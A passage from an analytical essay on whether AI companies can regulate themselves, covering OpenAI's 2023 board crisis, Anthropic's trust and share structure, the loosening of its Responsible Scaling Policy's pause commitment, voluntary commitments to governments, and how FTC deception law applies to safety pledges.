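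Late on Tuesday 21 November, OpenAI announced an agreement for Altman to return. Only Adam D'Angelo stayed from the board that had dismissed Altman, and two new members joined him.

The board had the authority to remove Altman. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the events for OpenAI, concluded in March 2024 that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, although Altman's conduct had not required them to remove him. No court or shareholder overturned the decision. Altman could not lawfully have reinstated himself, and he returned only because directors agreed.

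The directors could not enforce their decision without consequences they were unwilling to accept. OpenAI depended on its staff, and the staff could leave. Microsoft's offer to hire them made that threat credible, since Microsoft had computers, money and a licence to OpenAI's technology. According to the staff letter, the directors had told OpenAI's leaders that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission", so they could in principle have refused to give in. But the staff would probably have continued the same work at Microsoft, where the board had no say, though a law about releasing AI models would still have applied.

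H. L. A. Hart's account of rules also helps explain what happened. The directors had a legal power, but few of the people they governed accepted its use as a reason to comply.

The OpenAI board's firing of Sam Altman in 2023 is an imperfect test of a safety rule, because the directors never publicly named a rule he had broken. WilmerHale found that they acted because of a breakdown of trust, not worries about product safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said in 2024 that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. A board that could point to a published rule and a clear breach might have kept the support of more staff, though we can't know that from one case.

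Several commentators took the reinstatement as proof that AI companies cannot regulate themselves. It is strong evidence that this board could not control this chief executive for more than five days, which supports the charge that self-regulation does not work. But the episode counts against the charge that self-regulation is a contradiction in terms, since one part of a company did exercise authority over another.

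### Anthropic's trust

The AI company Anthropic put its overseers in a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so Delaware law requires its directors to balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, gives that purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". The filing describes the trustees as "financially disinterested".

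The shares that Anthropic offered to the public that November come with little control. It divided votes among five classes of stock:

| Class | Main holders | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| T | The trust, with one share | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |
| F | A company belonging to the seven co-founders, with one share | 50.1% on general matters, including the election of the other directors |
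| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only |
| A | Public investors and the co-founders | One vote per share, and at most 49.9% in total on general matters |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires a vote |

#### Who appoints the overseers

Anthropic says the trustees choose their own successors "in consultation with Anthropic". In the autumn of 2026, four of the five seats were occupied. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the trustees as the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a Harvard physicist and Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks they look like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

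*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management. If they thought a release was too dangerous, they could advise against it or replace directors, but they could not forbid it themselves. Because they act through the board, it matters whether they keep their seats on it filled. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that the trust's appointees had become a majority of the board. By 7 October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), one of the trust's four board seats was vacant, which left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by stockholders. The company's charter at the time let the chief executive break ties, so on paper he could have cast the deciding vote on a rule meant to restrain him.

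KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that, as a side effect, the trust's control also makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under the stock exchange's rules, which exempts it from having an independent committee to nominate directors. Anthropic used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee. She is a co-founder and the chief executive's sister. But both members of the board's safety and risk committee are directors whom the trust elected.

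#### Who can amend the arrangement

Outsiders had trouble finding out how strong the trust was. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay written before the share offering, argued that stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish it, and that Anthropic had not published the details. In June, Fortune (2026) described a "kill switch" held by a supermajority of investors. But loops found no such override in the charter itself. Converting the trust's special share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent, so any way to dismantle the trust without its consent had to be in the trust agreement, which was not public. Four days before the filing, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, still called the trust opaque.

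Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that Anthropic's founders and employees can together overrule the trust. Something similar happened at OpenAI, where the chief executive and his staff defeated the board by threatening to leave. At Anthropic, such a coalition could defeat the trust by voting, without anyone having to resign.

Still, the founders cannot do it alone, because they would have to persuade employees who joined Anthropic for its safety policies and might side with the trustees. In Hobbes's terms, the founders are bound to someone else, though founders and employees as a group are much closer to being bound only to themselves.

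The balance will change if the founders leave. Lichtenberg reports that their special share lapses after 90 days with fewer than three of them in the founders' company, while the trust's share has no expiry date. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once the founders' share lapses.

#### Who can sue

Under the terms that Anthropic's outside lawyers described in 2023, members of the public could not sue to make the trustees do their job. The company could enforce the trust, and so could groups of stockholders that had held enough of its equity for long enough. So those who could sue the trustees were mostly the people the trustees were supposed to restrain, or investors who might prefer faster releases.

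Delaware law also lets stockholders in a listed public benefit corporation sue to enforce the directors' duty to balance competing interests, if they own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares closed at $88.91 on 20 November. At that price, about 22,500 shares would be enough, which a pension fund could easily own. But the statute protects directors who make an informed and disinterested decision, unless no one of sound judgment would have approved it. It also gives no right to sue to people harmed by a released model.

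### Insulating the overseers

The structures at OpenAI and Anthropic place oversight at the top of the company. Caputo argues that this is not enough, because a board depends on what people lower down tell it. He wants the safety teams inside AI companies to have some of the protections that American law has given independent agencies. His main example is the Federal Reserve. Its governors serve staggered terms of 14 years, the president cannot dismiss them without cause, and the bank funds itself from interest on government securities. It can therefore raise interest rates before an election even if the president would prefer otherwise.

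Caputo applied the comparison to OpenAI's arrangements as they stood in 2024. A Preparedness Team tested models for dangerous abilities and reported to a Safety Advisory Group, which decided whether to send a case to management and the board. Management chose what to do, and the board could overrule it. But the chief executive appointed the advisory group after consulting the board, its membership rotated every year, and nothing protected members from removal. If the team found a danger and the group disagreed, the group could recommend doing nothing. The board was therefore supposed to oversee the chief executive using information from people the chief executive had appointed.

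He proposes that the board ratify appointments to these groups, that members have protection against removal, and that their work have separate funding that does not depend on the company's growth. These changes would bring the safety staff closer to Mitnick's uninvolved regulator. But staff who owned company shares would still not be fully uninvolved, because their wealth would depend on releases.

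Caputo admits that safety teams able to stand up to management would slow decisions down and use money that could go towards useful products. He thinks they are worth having anyway because an AI company's interest in profit can diverge from the public's interest in safety.

His proposal would not have saved OpenAI's board in 2023. The directors were already protected from removal, and they left because the staff threatened to quit. The proposal might have helped them earlier by giving them reliable information and perhaps a documented breach to show the employees.

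The agencies that Caputo wants to copy have since lost some of their own protection. Lawfare reports that in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court held that the president can fire a federal trade commissioner to advance his policies, despite a law limiting such removals. A private company can still protect its safety staff, but the ruling shows that such protection lasts only as long as those with the power to remove it leave it in place. At an AI company, that is usually the board, which could withdraw the safety team's protections at its next meeting.

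A company can prevent this by making the change depend on an outsider's consent, as Odysseus did with his crew. But the more control it hands over, the less the arrangement resembles firm-level self-regulation. Caputo thinks AI companies would still need external regulation even if they adopted all his suggestions.

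## Breaking a promise and breaking an enforceable rule

A company that keeps control of its releases can still promise outsiders that it will use that control in a certain way. People rely on promises and sometimes go to great trouble to keep them, though the critics think a promise adds very little, since without the law a safety rule is "only" a promise. We therefore need to know what a promise adds to a plan before we compare it with an enforceable rule.

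### What a promise creates

If Ann tells Ben that she will probably drive to the airport on Friday, she can still change her plans, but if she promises to drive him there, she owes him the lift. In *Promises and Obligations* (1977), the philosopher Joseph Raz explained the difference by treating promising as a power. A person can create an obligation by communicating the intention to take one on, just as the owner of a house can transfer it by signing a document. The promise gives Ben a right to the lift, and only he can release Ann from her promise. Raz also thought that a promise rules out some of the reasons Ann would otherwise weigh. If a friend invites her to lunch on Friday, she shouldn't consider whether lunch would be more fun than the drive.

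T. M. Scanlon, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), derived the obligation to keep a promise from the assurance the promise gives. Ann knows that Ben wants to be sure of a lift, she deliberately leads him to count on one, and both of them know this. Scanlon argued that Ann then has to drive Ben unless he releases her or she has a special justification, such as an emergency at home.

Scanlon also described a weaker duty. If Ann promised nothing but carelessly let Ben think she would drive him, she has to take reasonable steps to prevent him from losing out. A phone call on Wednesday, while he can still book a taxi, is normally enough. If she promised, the call is not enough, because Ben wanted to be sure of a lift, not just a warning. Companies often give notice that they are dropping a commitment. This may satisfy the weaker duty, but it does not release them from a promise unless the people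 they made it to agree.

### Who holds a promise to the public

When a company promises "the public" that it will not release dangerous models, it is hard to say who could let it off.

A company may be making its promise to every member of the public. It would then need the consent of billions of people to be released, which would make the promise stricter than almost any that people make to one another. The promise might instead be made to the public as a single body, but that body cannot give or refuse consent unless a government speaks for it. The idea that a government does so is most plausible where governments asked for the promise, as the White House did in 2023 and the British and South Korean governments did at the Seoul summit in 2024.

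On Scanlon's account, the promise would be owed to people who wanted an assurance and whom the company meant to assure. They might include employees who joined because of a safety policy, or officials who put off legislation because of it. These people could consent to a change in the policy, though companies rarely ask them. A dangerous model could also harm someone who has never heard of the company. The company gave her no assurance, but its duty not to endanger her does not depend on a promise.

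If nobody else can waive the promise, a company that wants to get out of it will release itself. A public promise therefore looks rather like a promise to oneself, except that other people heard it and can punish the company for dropping it.

### Ways of not keeping a commitment

Reneging means failing to do what one promised while the promise still stands. A developer that promises to test every model before release, and then ships one untested, has reneged. People often use the same word for three other things:

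- revising a commitment, which means changing its terms for the future, usually by an announced procedure;
- withdrawing it, which means ending it altogether;
- reinterpreting it, which means leaving the words alone but changing what counts as keeping them.

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, provides a small example of reneging. Its first version required tests for dangerous abilities every three months. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted in its public log of changes to the policy that it had finished the latest round three days late, and that some of the tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out what a model can do (Anthropic, 2026). On the same day, it revised the policy to extend the interval to six months. The company was relaxing a rule it had just broken, although its explanation, that the short interval led to rushed testing, is plausible.

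In 2018, after protests by employees, Google announced that it would not develop AI for weapons or surveillance, as Wildeford recounts in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*. In 2025 it removed the commitment, citing competition and geopolitics.

Reinterpretation is harder to identify because the company will usually say it is applying the words correctly. In March 2025 Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model without publishing a report on its safety tests, saying the release was experimental. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was keeping them, and no one had the authority to settle the dispute.

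### Who changes the rule and who judges

An enforceable rule would have given them such an authority. The two arrangements also differ in other ways:

| | Public promise by one firm | Enforceable legal rule |
|---|---|---|
| Who may change it | The firm | A legislature, agency or court |
| Who investigates | The firm, and outsiders who depend largely on what it discloses | An authority that can demand documents and testimony |
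| Who judges | The firm decides whether it complied, and others form opinions | An agency or court |
| What the breaker loses | Trust, and perhaps staff, customers or investors | The same, plus a fine or other penalty |

Outsiders can do some of the investigating without a law. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's August 2026 report on the risks of AI that automates AI research, with access to extensive non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from the review, but METR could disclose any redactions.

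METR could publish its disagreement but could not make Anthropic act on it. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a designated member of staff, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve it if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on risks that other developers already pose. All of these people belong to Anthropic or to the Trust, which Anthropic set up to oversee itself.

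### What it costs to break each

Economists often treat breaking a rule as a decision about costs and benefits, an approach that Gary Becker made famous in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). We can apply it to a firm that cares only about money. Let G be what the firm gains by breaking its word, and R the value of the reputation it loses. With reputation alone, the firm breaks its word when

G > R.

Now add enforcement. Let p be the chance that the firm has to pay a penalty, and F the size of the penalty. The expected penalty is p times F, so the firm breaks the rule when

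G > R + pF.

Suppose a developer would gain $50 million by releasing a model that its own safety rule prohibits, and would lose $20 million from the damage to its reputation. If there is a law, the chance of a penalty is 0.3. These figures are invented.

| Arrangement | Expected cost of breaking the rule | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Promise only | $20 million | Breaks it |
| Law with a $1 million fine | $20 million + 0.3 × $1 million = $20.3 million | Breaks it |
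| Law with a $200 million fine | $20 million + 0.3 × $200 million = $80 million | Keeps it |

The law changes the developer's decision only if the fine exceeds $100 million, because the developer sees a 30% chance of paying it and the expected fine must exceed the $30 million shortfall.

The $1 million fine, also the most California can charge for one violation of its law on AI developers, adds only $300,000 to the deterrent. Nearly all of the deterrent comes from reputation. A developer that stood to lose $60 million in reputation would keep its promise without a law, while one with no reputation to lose would break the law for any gain above $300,000. Legal compulsion can therefore be weaker than a promise, even though only the legal rule meets the critics' definition of regulation.

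Promises are also weaker than these sums imply, because a company can openly withdraw a promise instead of breaking it, which will probably annoy people less. If withdrawal costs our developer only $10 million in reputation, it will withdraw once the gain exceeds $10 million, and the $20 million penalty for reneging will never apply. A company cannot withdraw from a statute, though it can lobby for repeal.

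The model also leaves out injunctions. A court can order a company to stop a release, and directors who defy the order may go to prison for contempt, so the law can be effective even where the fine is trivial. Many managers obey the law because it is the law, as Hart would expect, without working out p and F.

R also depends on the law. A court's finding that a company broke a rule may damage its reputation far more than a critic's accusation would. A small fine can have the opposite effect. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied Israeli day-care centres that began to fine parents who collected their children late. More parents came late, and they kept doing so after the centres dropped the fine. The parents may have come to see lateness as a service they could buy. A company might likewise come to see a modest penalty as the price of an unsafe release.

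### Anthropic's promise to pause

The best-known promise by an AI developer was in the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023). It defined a series of "AI Safety Levels", modelled loosely on the American government's biosafety levels for dangerous germs. Each level matched dangerous abilities with safeguards. Level 3, for instance, included models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. Before training one, Anthropic would have to protect the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to run it, against criminals and terrorists.

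Anthropic would test its models after every fourfold increase in effective computing power and every three months. It aimed to set the tests to give warning well before a model became dangerous. If a model reached the next level before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models". *Responsible Capability Scaling*, the company's response to the British government, called this commitment perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

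The policy did affect what Anthropic did. No law required filters that block requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, but *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky 2026) describes how the policy pushed many departments to cooperate on them. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have made the filters so robust without something very like the policy. He works at Anthropic and later led the policy's rewriting, so he is not a neutral witness, but he criticized much else in the old version.

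The first version also limited how Anthropic could weaken it. The board had to approve changes after consulting the trust, and the company expected most changes to be small. It foresaw loosening the policy substantially only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a rogue state was scaling up so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. It would then consult governments and make its case publicly as far as possible. A footnote added that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for Anthropic's to be dangerous.

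Later versions loosened these limits. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, trace how the exception for emergencies grew. From October 2024, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if any other developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. If it did, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the American government to regulate. In March 2025, it dropped a promise to define the tests for each level before building models at the level below. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the whole policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

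Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the general commitment to pause. Anthropic separated the steps it would take regardless of what its rivals did from those it recommended for the whole industry, and wrote that it could not commit to following the recommendations unilaterally. It kept its existing level 3 safeguards. It also promised to publish reports every three to six months on the overall risk of its models, and a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" of goals that it described as "not hard commitments".

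Anthropic still promises to delay highly capable models in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all its leading competitors can make such an argument, it will wait until it matches them. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards and could relax them if others were lax, whereas it now starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if others do so or if it has a clear lead.

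In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it might also pause in other situations. In version 3.4 of the policy, from July and still current on 2 December, it writes that it "would strongly consider pausing" in such cases. This statement reflects something of the company's attitude, but Anthropic could hardly break it, since it could consider a pause and decide against one.

#### The company's reasons

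Anthropic's announcement of version 3.0 (2026) gives three main reasons for the change. The first is that the thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer show that the risk was low, but longer studies had not shown that it was high. The second is that governments had moved more slowly than Anthropic hoped. The third is that a single company might find the safeguards for later levels impossible to implement. The announcement cites a report by the research organisation RAND that called the highest standard of security for model weights "currently not possible".

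Karnofsky adds that the pause commitment distorted Anthropic's judgment of risk. If the company declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have to pause or slow down, perhaps for years. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that its models lacked the relevant abilities. He does not think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result.

Karnofsky's admission partly supports the critics. When a company judges its own case, a stricter promise gives it a stronger motive to judge leniently. Anthropic responded mainly by making the consequences of crossing a threshold less severe. It could have kept the consequences and let someone else make the judgment, though Karnofsky says suitable reviewers are hard to find. Version 3.2 moved slightly toward outside judgment by letting the trust request external reviews and approve the reviewers.

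### How rivals can undo a promise

Anthropic's central argument was about competitors. Suppose our developer would lose $10 million by delaying a model if its rivals also delayed theirs, but $50 million if they released theirs and took its customers. Breaking the promise to delay would cost it $20 million in reputation. The developer will keep its promise if its rivals delay and break it if they release, even though it is equally sincere and its audience cares equally in both cases.

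Wildeford describes the situation as a prisoner's dilemma. All the companies would be better off if everyone were careful, but each gains by cutting corners whatever the others do, so they all do. A law can help because it applies to every company, so a careful one doesn't have to fall behind.

Karnofsky does not think the prisoner's dilemma fits. He believes some companies not far behind the leaders would treat a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity. If those companies would rather race than have everyone hold back, even mutual promises would not restrain them, and somebody would have to force them to stop. Semafor reported that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators.

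Profit is only part of the argument. Anthropic also claims that a unilateral pause could make the world less safe, because careless developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. This may be true, but it gives a company an unselfish reason to break its promise just when keeping it becomes expensive, and outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the company is acting for that reason or for money.

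Williams and Freund say this argument leaves out a benefit of pausing. A pause would send a credible signal that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and others might act. Karnofsky replies that in the present political climate a pause would make Anthropic look "deluded and over-alarmist" and encourage its competitors. He does not rule out a pause in other circumstances, but he does not trust anyone to specify them in advance.

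Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether we lose control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back. If competitors can make a company less willing to do so, a requirement that covers all of them matters more.

### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Karnofsky thinks Anthropic revised a policy it had always been free to revise. The board approved version 3.0, and the company announced it. Anthropic also made the change before it faced the choice it feared, between pausing and letting less careful rivals take the lead. He adds that Anthropic had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. That fits the October 2024 version well, but the first version left much less room for this.

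In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic broke promises that people had relied on. He credits the company for saying so before the commitment came due, because he thinks openly dropping a promise shows more integrity than silently breaking it later. But he doesn't think this honesty cancels the consequences of breaking the promises.

The strongest evidence for his view is what Anthropic's employees told people. He quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, as saying that employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. In a comment on Karnofsky's post, Habryka recalls that they called it an explicit commitment and told him to hold Anthropic to it. These are one critic's memories of private conversations, but the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger had also written publicly that the conditions for a pause were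 "very clear", and rebuked someone who doubted it. After the change, Hubinger said he had meant only that the policy stated clearly where the lines were, not that they would never move.

Another employee, Drake Thomas, conceded more. He wrote that many of his colleagues' statements in 2023 and 2024, and much of the policy's original text, had presented "a much more ironclad view" of the commitments than version 3.0 did, and that this deserved criticism. But he noted that no version of the policy had made clear what a "commitment" was. The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that Anthropic had used the firmer impression to dismiss critics and recruit people who worried about safety. If he is right, the company benefited from appearing to promise more than it intended.

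Whether Anthropic broke a promise depends on what it promised. If it promised to follow its policy, including any changes made by the proper procedure, then it kept its word. If it promised to pause, it needed the people it had assured to release it from that promise, and announcing the change did not do that. The published text mostly supports the first reading, because it described the procedure for changes. The employees' statements support the second. It seems fair to say that Anthropic withdrew the pause commitment and did not renege on it, but that people who joined or supported the company because its staff had called the commitment firm have a good case that it broke a promise to them.

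The sequence of versions also supports Hobbes's point about rules that their author can repeal. Anthropic had limited its own freedom to loosen the policy, but its board could loosen that limit too, and eventually dropped the commitment without claiming an emergency.

Even some critics think Anthropic was right to drop the commitment. Habryka called the old policy "obviously unworkable" but still wanted the company held accountable for abandoning it. Karnofsky would prefer people to judge each revision on its merits, without presuming that loosening a commitment is bad. In the model's terms, he wants a smaller penalty for withdrawal. That would make bad rules easier to remove but weaken every remaining promise, including the new ones in version 3.0. Mowshowitz makes much the same objection when he writes that people's anger at broken commitments was the enforcement mechanism.

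Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that on 10 November that year Anthropic said it had met its policy's threshold for AI doubling the pace of AI progress. It based this on what it expected from future models, and had said the day before that its newest released model did not meet the threshold. Williams and Freund had traced an earlier wording of the threshold to one of the higher levels in the old policy, and Karnofsky says that crossing that level would have required a unilateral pause or slowdown. Anthropic had withdrawn that promise less than nine months before the announcement. We can't be sure that the old policy would have made it stop, because the earlier wording has changed and the old policy had an exception for competitors.

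There is some evidence that companies also meet goals they have not promised to meet. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company completed one of its new goals in October, almost three months early. It built an automated system to find ways around its filters for biological weapons, and judged that the system did at least as well as the outsiders it pays to do the same work. This fits Karnofsky's view that ambitious but achievable goals motivate a company better than impossible ones. But Anthropic both set the goal and judged whether it had been met, and the goal did not require the company to hold back a profitable model.

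### The White House and Seoul commitments

We can learn little from one company's policy about how well companies in general keep their promises, but we can compare companies using the commitments that several of them made to governments.

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised, among other things, to test models for dangers before release, to protect unreleased model weights and to report publicly on what their models could and could not do. Eight more companies joined that September and Apple joined in July 2024, bringing the total to 16. The original companies intended the commitments to last until regulations covered substantially the same issues.

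A year after the first announcement, MIT Technology Review asked the original seven companies what they had done and had experts assess the answers. It found better testing and more work on marking AI-generated content, but no meaningful transparency or accountability. The assessment was journalistic and did not include a numerical score.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies against a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments, using what each company had publicly disclosed about its behaviour. The average score was 53%, and the highest, OpenAI's, was 83%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

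These scores measure disclosure as well as conduct. A company that guards its weights carefully but says nothing about it scores zero, and companies have some reason to keep quiet about security. The scores therefore don't show that 11 companies broke their promise. But outsiders can't tell which of them kept it, which is a serious problem for a public promise because people can punish only the breaches they know about. A security regulator could inspect a company's defences without publishing the details.

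The gap between the best score and the average also counts against the claim that voluntary commitments never work, because some companies disclosed a good deal that no law required. However, the study cannot show that the commitments caused this, since the companies might have disclosed it anyway.

The Seoul commitments of 2024 set an easier test, because each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Wildeford, writing from Paris, described a flurry of new or updated frameworks from companies such as Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. By March 2026 Williams and Freund counted 12 companies with frameworks, including Anthropic. Sixteen companies had made the original commitments and others had joined since, so by that count at least four had not kept their promise.

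The companies also promised at Seoul to hold back models whose risks exceed their frameworks' thresholds, and publishing a framework does not fulfil that promise. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray, Campos and colleagues (2025) marked the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries, and the scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best existing practice from all 12 would have scored 52%, so much of the shortfall came from omitting things that some competitor was already doing.

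Low marks on these criteria do not prove a breach, because the companies never promised to follow the standards of other industries. Stelling and colleagues also found that almost none of the frameworks specified a level of ability at which the developer would pause, which makes it hard to show that a company has broken a promise to do so.

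## How existing law can hold a firm to its public promises

A company that breaks a voluntary safety promise can still end up in court. Critics who call a voluntary rule "only a promise" are right that no law required it, but once the company has made it, it may fall under laws on honesty towards customers and investors, contracts, charities and dangerous activities. Most of these laws are much older than the AI industry.

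What a court can do depends on what the company did wrong. Suppose a developer says that it tests every model for dangerous abilities before release:

| Alleged wrong | Example | Law that might apply |
|---|---|---|
| Broken promise | The developer agreed with a hospital to test a model, and did not | Contract |
| Misleading statement | The developer tells customers that it tests every model, but skips some | Consumer protection, securities law |
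| Breach of an independent duty | An untested model damages a hospital's computers | Negligence, public nuisance |

Negligence and nuisance law apply even to a developer that promised nothing. The duty not to mislead people also comes from the law rather than the promise, and a developer can meet it by saying nothing. So a court that punishes a misleading safety claim is requiring the developer to be honest, but not to run tests.

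### Deception under the Federal Trade Commission Act

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in American commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer-protection agency, explained in a 1983 policy statement what it must show to prove deception:

- the company made a claim, left something out or did something that was likely to mislead consumers;
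- consumers who took it that way were acting reasonably;
- the point was material, meaning that it was likely to affect people's decisions about a product.

The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. Only the FTC can sue under Section 5, but anyone can ask it to act, as the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, did in *In re OpenAI* (2024). Most states have similar laws that their attorneys general enforce.

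A company that misleads the public for the first time may pay nothing. The FTC usually responds with an order to stop, often lasting 20 years, and can generally seek fines only if the company then violates that order. Refunds for customers became harder to get in 2021, when the Supreme Court held in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* that the agency could not obtain them under Section 13(b) of the FTC Act, the provision it had usually relied on.

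#### From Facebook's promise to a $5 billion penalty

Facebook let users limit who could see their information, for example to their friends. No federal law had required it to offer this choice. In November 2011 the FTC alleged that the settings did not work as Facebook had described, because apps that a user's friends had installed could still collect the user's information. The FTC also alleged that Facebook had shared personal information with advertisers after promising not to.

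The FTC also alleged that in December 2009 Facebook made public some information that users had chosen to hide, such as their lists of friends, without asking them first. The FTC called this unfair as well as deceptive, because Facebook had overridden choices that people made under the old terms.

Facebook settled without admitting the allegations and paid no fine. The final order, from August 2012, prohibited it from misrepresenting its privacy practices, which made its own description of its service a legal obligation. Facebook also had to obtain users' express consent before sharing information beyond their settings, and to hire independent assessors every two years for 20 years.

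In March 2018, newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users. Most had never taken the personality quiz that collected it, but their friends had. The FTC investigated and concluded that Facebook had continued to give apps the data of users' friends. Four months after the order became final, Facebook had removed a notice from its privacy settings page that warned users about this sharing.

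In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9% of its previous year's revenue. It also accepted a stricter order that required its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to certify compliance personally. Two of the five commissioners voted against the settlement because they thought it too weak.

The fine punished Facebook mainly for violating the 2012 order, not for its original claims. By 2019 this was regulation even by the critics' definition, but it came nearly ten years after Facebook's 2009 changes, which is longer than ChatGPT has been available.

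#### Vague pledges and pledges about the future

Facebook had made claims about how its website worked, which the FTC could check. A claim like "we take safety seriously" is much harder to prove false. Lawyers call such claims puffery, and courts assume that reasonable people do not rely on them.

Some pledges sound precise but leave the company discretion. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that opposed OpenAI's corporate restructuring, complains that the company had not updated its safety framework for 17 months. OpenAI had said it would review and potentially update the framework at least once a year. It could have reviewed the framework and left it unchanged, so the missing update does not prove that it broke its pledge.

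The FTC would have to show that a pledge about the future was misleading when the company made it, perhaps because the company never intended to keep it. A later failure to keep the pledge is not enough. A pledge can also imply something untrue about the present. A developer that promises to pause if a model proves too dangerous implies that it has some way of telling. If it has no tests for this, the promise may mislead people from the start.

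The FTC would find it hard to bring a case over Anthropic's promise to pause. Anthropic withdrew the promise openly, and changing its mind is not deception. Statements by employees who described the commitment as firmer than it was are better evidence, but those employees were mostly talking to other people in AI safety, and the FTC would need to show that the claim mattered to customers choosing a product. Section 5 of the FTC Act is poorly suited to enforcing a promise meant to protect everyone, including people who never buy anything from Anthropic.

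Withdrawing a promise can be unlawful. In 2004 the FTC brought a case against Gateway Learning, which sold the "Hooked on Phonics" reading kits. The company had promised not to share its customers' personal information, then changed its privacy policy and applied the new version to information it already held. The FTC said this was unfair. Those customers could not take back the information they had given, whereas someone who subscribed to a chatbot because of a safety policy can usually cancel.

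#### Whether this makes volunteering a trap

Deception law seems to punish the wrong companies. Suppose two developers have equally poor security, but only one has publicly promised good security. Only that developer has misled anyone, so only it is liable for deception. A cautious lawyer would advise both to publish as little as possible, and most of the companies that made the White House commitments already disclose little about how they secure their models.

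Something similar may have happened with climate pledges. The climate consultancy South Pole reported in 2022 that about a quarter of surveyed companies with science-based targets did not plan to publicise them. Fear of lawsuits is one plausible reason, though the survey did not establish it.

A company can avoid liability by describing its practices accurately. Companies also gain from their pledges, through benefits such as customers, recruits and goodwill from officials, so it seems fair that they should bear the same risk as any advertiser if the pledges are misleading.

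Deception law still gives developers an incentive to be vague. Prosecutors can check whether a developer kept a promise to delay any model scoring above 20% on a particular test, but they cannot check a promise to "act responsibly". This incentive does not justify excusing false claims, but it is a good reason not to rely on deception law alone. One solution is to require every developer to publish its safety rules, as California now does, so that none can stay silent.

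### Contract and reliance

Promises ordinarily become legally binding through a contract. Usually one party makes an offer, another accepts it, and each gives the other something. A company that makes a pledge to the public normally gets no acceptance from anyone and nothing specific in return.

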